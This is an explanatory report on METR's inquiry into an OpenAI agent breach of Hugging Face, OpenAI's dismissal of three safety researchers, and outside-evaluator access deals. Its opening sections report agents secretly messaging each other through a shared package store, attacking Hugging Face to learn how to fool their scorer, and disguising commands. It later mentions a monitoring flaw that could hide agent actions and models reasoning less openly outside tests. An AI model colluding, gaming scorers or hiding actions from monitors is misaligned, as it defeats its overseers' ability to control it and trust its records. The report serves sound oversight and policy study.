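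### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

Greenblatt also helped METR investigate the Hugging Face breach, as a contractor alongside METR staff Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Korbak was their technical contact at OpenAI. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, but invited them back twice to give them more data and answer questions.

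OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks, and each was supposed to work alone. The investigators found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that could not be completed by the permitted method, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them.

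METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, far more than three people could read, so they relied heavily on AI systems to analyse them. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. The agents' commands alone would have shown what they did but given few clues about why. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, however, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, so investigators could not trust every record.

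OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, excluding a later compromise of its own systems and its handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, though METR could say whether anything important was missing. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. METR acknowledged that some of its judgement calls took into account the need to keep companies willing to invite investigators in, but it stood by its conclusions.

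People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak says he warned that METR would not get enough access. METR published its findings on 26 August, and they attracted a lot of attention. Jacob Coxon said they had alarmed him shortly before he resigned from Anthropic, and METR's president testified to the US Senate about the breach on 30 September.

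### The search for a leak

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he shared the worry about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating who had leaked the details.

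According to Hindustan Times, security staff interviewed Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its models' designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source of the leak and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

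Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential and says he never shares such material with reporters. Redwood and METR, which has since hired him, said they take confidentiality seriously.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first said that the researchers had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. On 9 October its research leaders gave a longer statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described in public.

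The research leaders did not say what this breach was. They said that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and that a public argument was unlikely to resolve anything. They also wrote that the company forgives good-faith mistakes, encourages critical debate about safety and does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns.

OpenAI told journalists that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information was not confined to their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It had not approved the use of Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said Wang's access to an executive's email was not in itself a problem.

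### The researchers' account

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, according to posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

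Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she originally had permission to do so for recruiting, and had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier. Its technical staff did not remove it, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox alongside her own. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes and did not share its contents.

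All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak and colleagues wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that they had acted within the norms of the time, and that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face inquiry during the work. They added that the leak to The Information had damaged their efforts to agree limits across companies. They had also heard rumours accusing them over a board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

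Korbak believes OpenAI really dismissed him because he warned that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

### How far the evidence goes

Neither side disputes that Korbak used Signal to communicate with Greenblatt or that Wang opened an email meant for someone else. They disagree about whether such conduct justified dismissal and whether there was anything worse. Only OpenAI can show that there was, and it has not done so. That is a reason to doubt its account, but it does not prove the account false, because an employer can have legal and ethical reasons to keep such details private.

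The three had criticised the industry openly. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, and Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, according to thezvi. OpenAI had let them speak, and it began its investigation after a leak rather than after one of their posts, though it may have wanted to be rid of such critics.

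OpenAI had already dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in 2024, reportedly after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the stated reason was a pretext and that he had angered the company by taking security concerns to its board. Both episodes fit a company that is strict about leaks, but they also fit one that uses leak investigations against its critics.

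OpenAI's treatment of other staff would help to tell these explanations apart. If it knew of employees who discussed similar work on Signal but had not campaigned on safety, and only warned them, the researchers' case would be much stronger. If it dismissed those employees too, OpenAI's own case would be much stronger.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak called them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Suppose 60% of innocent researchers use them and 90% of leakers do. An investigator who saw a 10% chance that a researcher had leaked should raise it only to about 14% after learning that the researcher used them. OpenAI could still object, separately from any leak, to staff deleting work messages.

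### The trade-off with informal channels

Safety researchers have practical reasons to use private chats. An evaluator examining a log may need to know what a label means, and someone who knows her can answer in a minute. Waiting a day for a lawyer to relay the answer would have used up half of METR's first visit to OpenAI. People are also more willing to admit they are worried or unsure when they trust the other person and don't expect a manager to read the message. Korbak and colleagues argued that close communication with METR had been essential to building trust.

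But deleting a conversation also deletes the evidence of what people said. If a manager approves a discussion informally and the discussion then disappears, the employee may be unable to prove that she had permission or that she left out the secrets, and her employer cannot check. OpenAI's investigators had to judge conversations they could not fully read, and the researchers had lost messages that might have cleared them.

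Greenblatt's different roles made this harder. He was campaigning for limits on model architecture, had publicly urged an investigation of the breach, and then saw OpenAI's transcripts as one of METR's investigators. His knowledge of the subject made him useful in each role, but a company could reasonably worry that someone answering his questions about the breach might reveal something that mattered to the campaign, even if nobody meant harm. A few words can convey the main idea behind a new design, and the company cannot make it secret again once a rival knows it.

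A record of permission would protect both sides. It could be a short written note for each project, listing who an employee may contact, what they may discuss and which app they should use. The three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind in their letter. Such rules would matter more because whistleblower law may not help. California's SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among those who can receive a protected report.

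### Formal access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic employees can therefore answer an evaluator's questions without wondering whether the conversation is a breach. Model architectures are an exception, because Anthropic thinks they carry a high risk of leaking.

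OpenAI had tried a more restricted arrangement over the summer. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. Both worked under escort, on devices that never left the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not checked this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got only a broad summary.

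In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What the evaluators could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Hugging Face inquiry, July to August | More than a thousand transcripts, over six days on site | A detailed report after OpenAI's redactions; METR could say if anything important was missing |
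| OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary; they could not independently disclose redactions |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR, October | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not architectures | Assessments without prior approval; METR can describe the limited redactions |
| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, November | Selected models, data and staff, depending on the task | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

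Anthropic's terms are the most generous, but they do not guarantee that the public learns the most important findings. On 5 November METR published an 11-week investigation that found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of what might slow this progress, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

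METR also acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that needing good relations with companies made it slower to challenge redactions. Friendly informal contacts can lead to the same problem, but evaluators in a formal arrangement can at least publish the terms, so readers know what a company was able to remove.

Excluding architectures also leaves out the subject that most worried Korbak and Balesni. Labs may be able to get round this by testing how readable a model's reasoning is, without revealing how the model works. For instance, a tester can give a model a hint and check whether its written reasoning shows that it used the hint. OpenAI has published datasets and code for measuring monitorability so that other developers can report results too. Companies could then agree on a minimum score instead of a list of forbidden designs, although a model might reason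 openly in the tests and less openly elsewhere.

### OpenAI's four outside assessors

Korbak, Balesni and Wang had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but the company signed its agreements with METR and the other three assessors on 16 November. In the same week, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

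Each assessor has a limited task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a narrower task than the survey it had proposed. Apollo will check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

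Thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They also cannot read internal Slack messages. Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's plan for employee-level access, and Korbak called this "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

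### Whether the dismissals discouraged others

Most of the evidence that the dismissals frightened other staff comes from the three dismissed researchers. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He was in a good position to hear this, but the colleagues who contacted him were probably more worried than most. He also had an interest in showing that the dismissals had done damage.

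Soon after the dismissals, thezvi observed that current staff had said nothing publicly. They may have been afraid, lacked the facts, or believed their employer. Some former employees, including Pamela Mishkin, predicted that the dismissals would deter dissent, but they did not report seeing this happen inside the company.

The prediction is plausible even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. An engineer might stand to lose $1 million in shares if OpenAI dismissed her. If she thinks each informal message to an evaluator carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of dismissal, each has an expected cost of $1,000, and few questions are worth that much to her. A written rule that clearly allowed such messages would remove most of that cost. Without one, she may stop sending messages that OpenAI would have approved.

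The risk also falls on a small group. Far fewer OpenAI employees can have exchanged messages with METR about the breach than signed the July letter on pacing, so each of them had more reason to think that the company might look at their phone next. The three researchers also connected several organisations. By dismissing them, OpenAI lost two lead authors of the monitorability paper and METR's technical contact, whether or not the dismissals deterred anyone else.

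OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how many safety concerns its staff raised, and how often they spoke to outside evaluators, each month before and after the dismissals. A fall in both would support Korbak, though the evaluators' new terms could also reduce contact. Under Apollo's agreement, assessors approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an unapproved employee still cannot raise a concern with Apollo in confidence, even if the dismissals have not deterred her.
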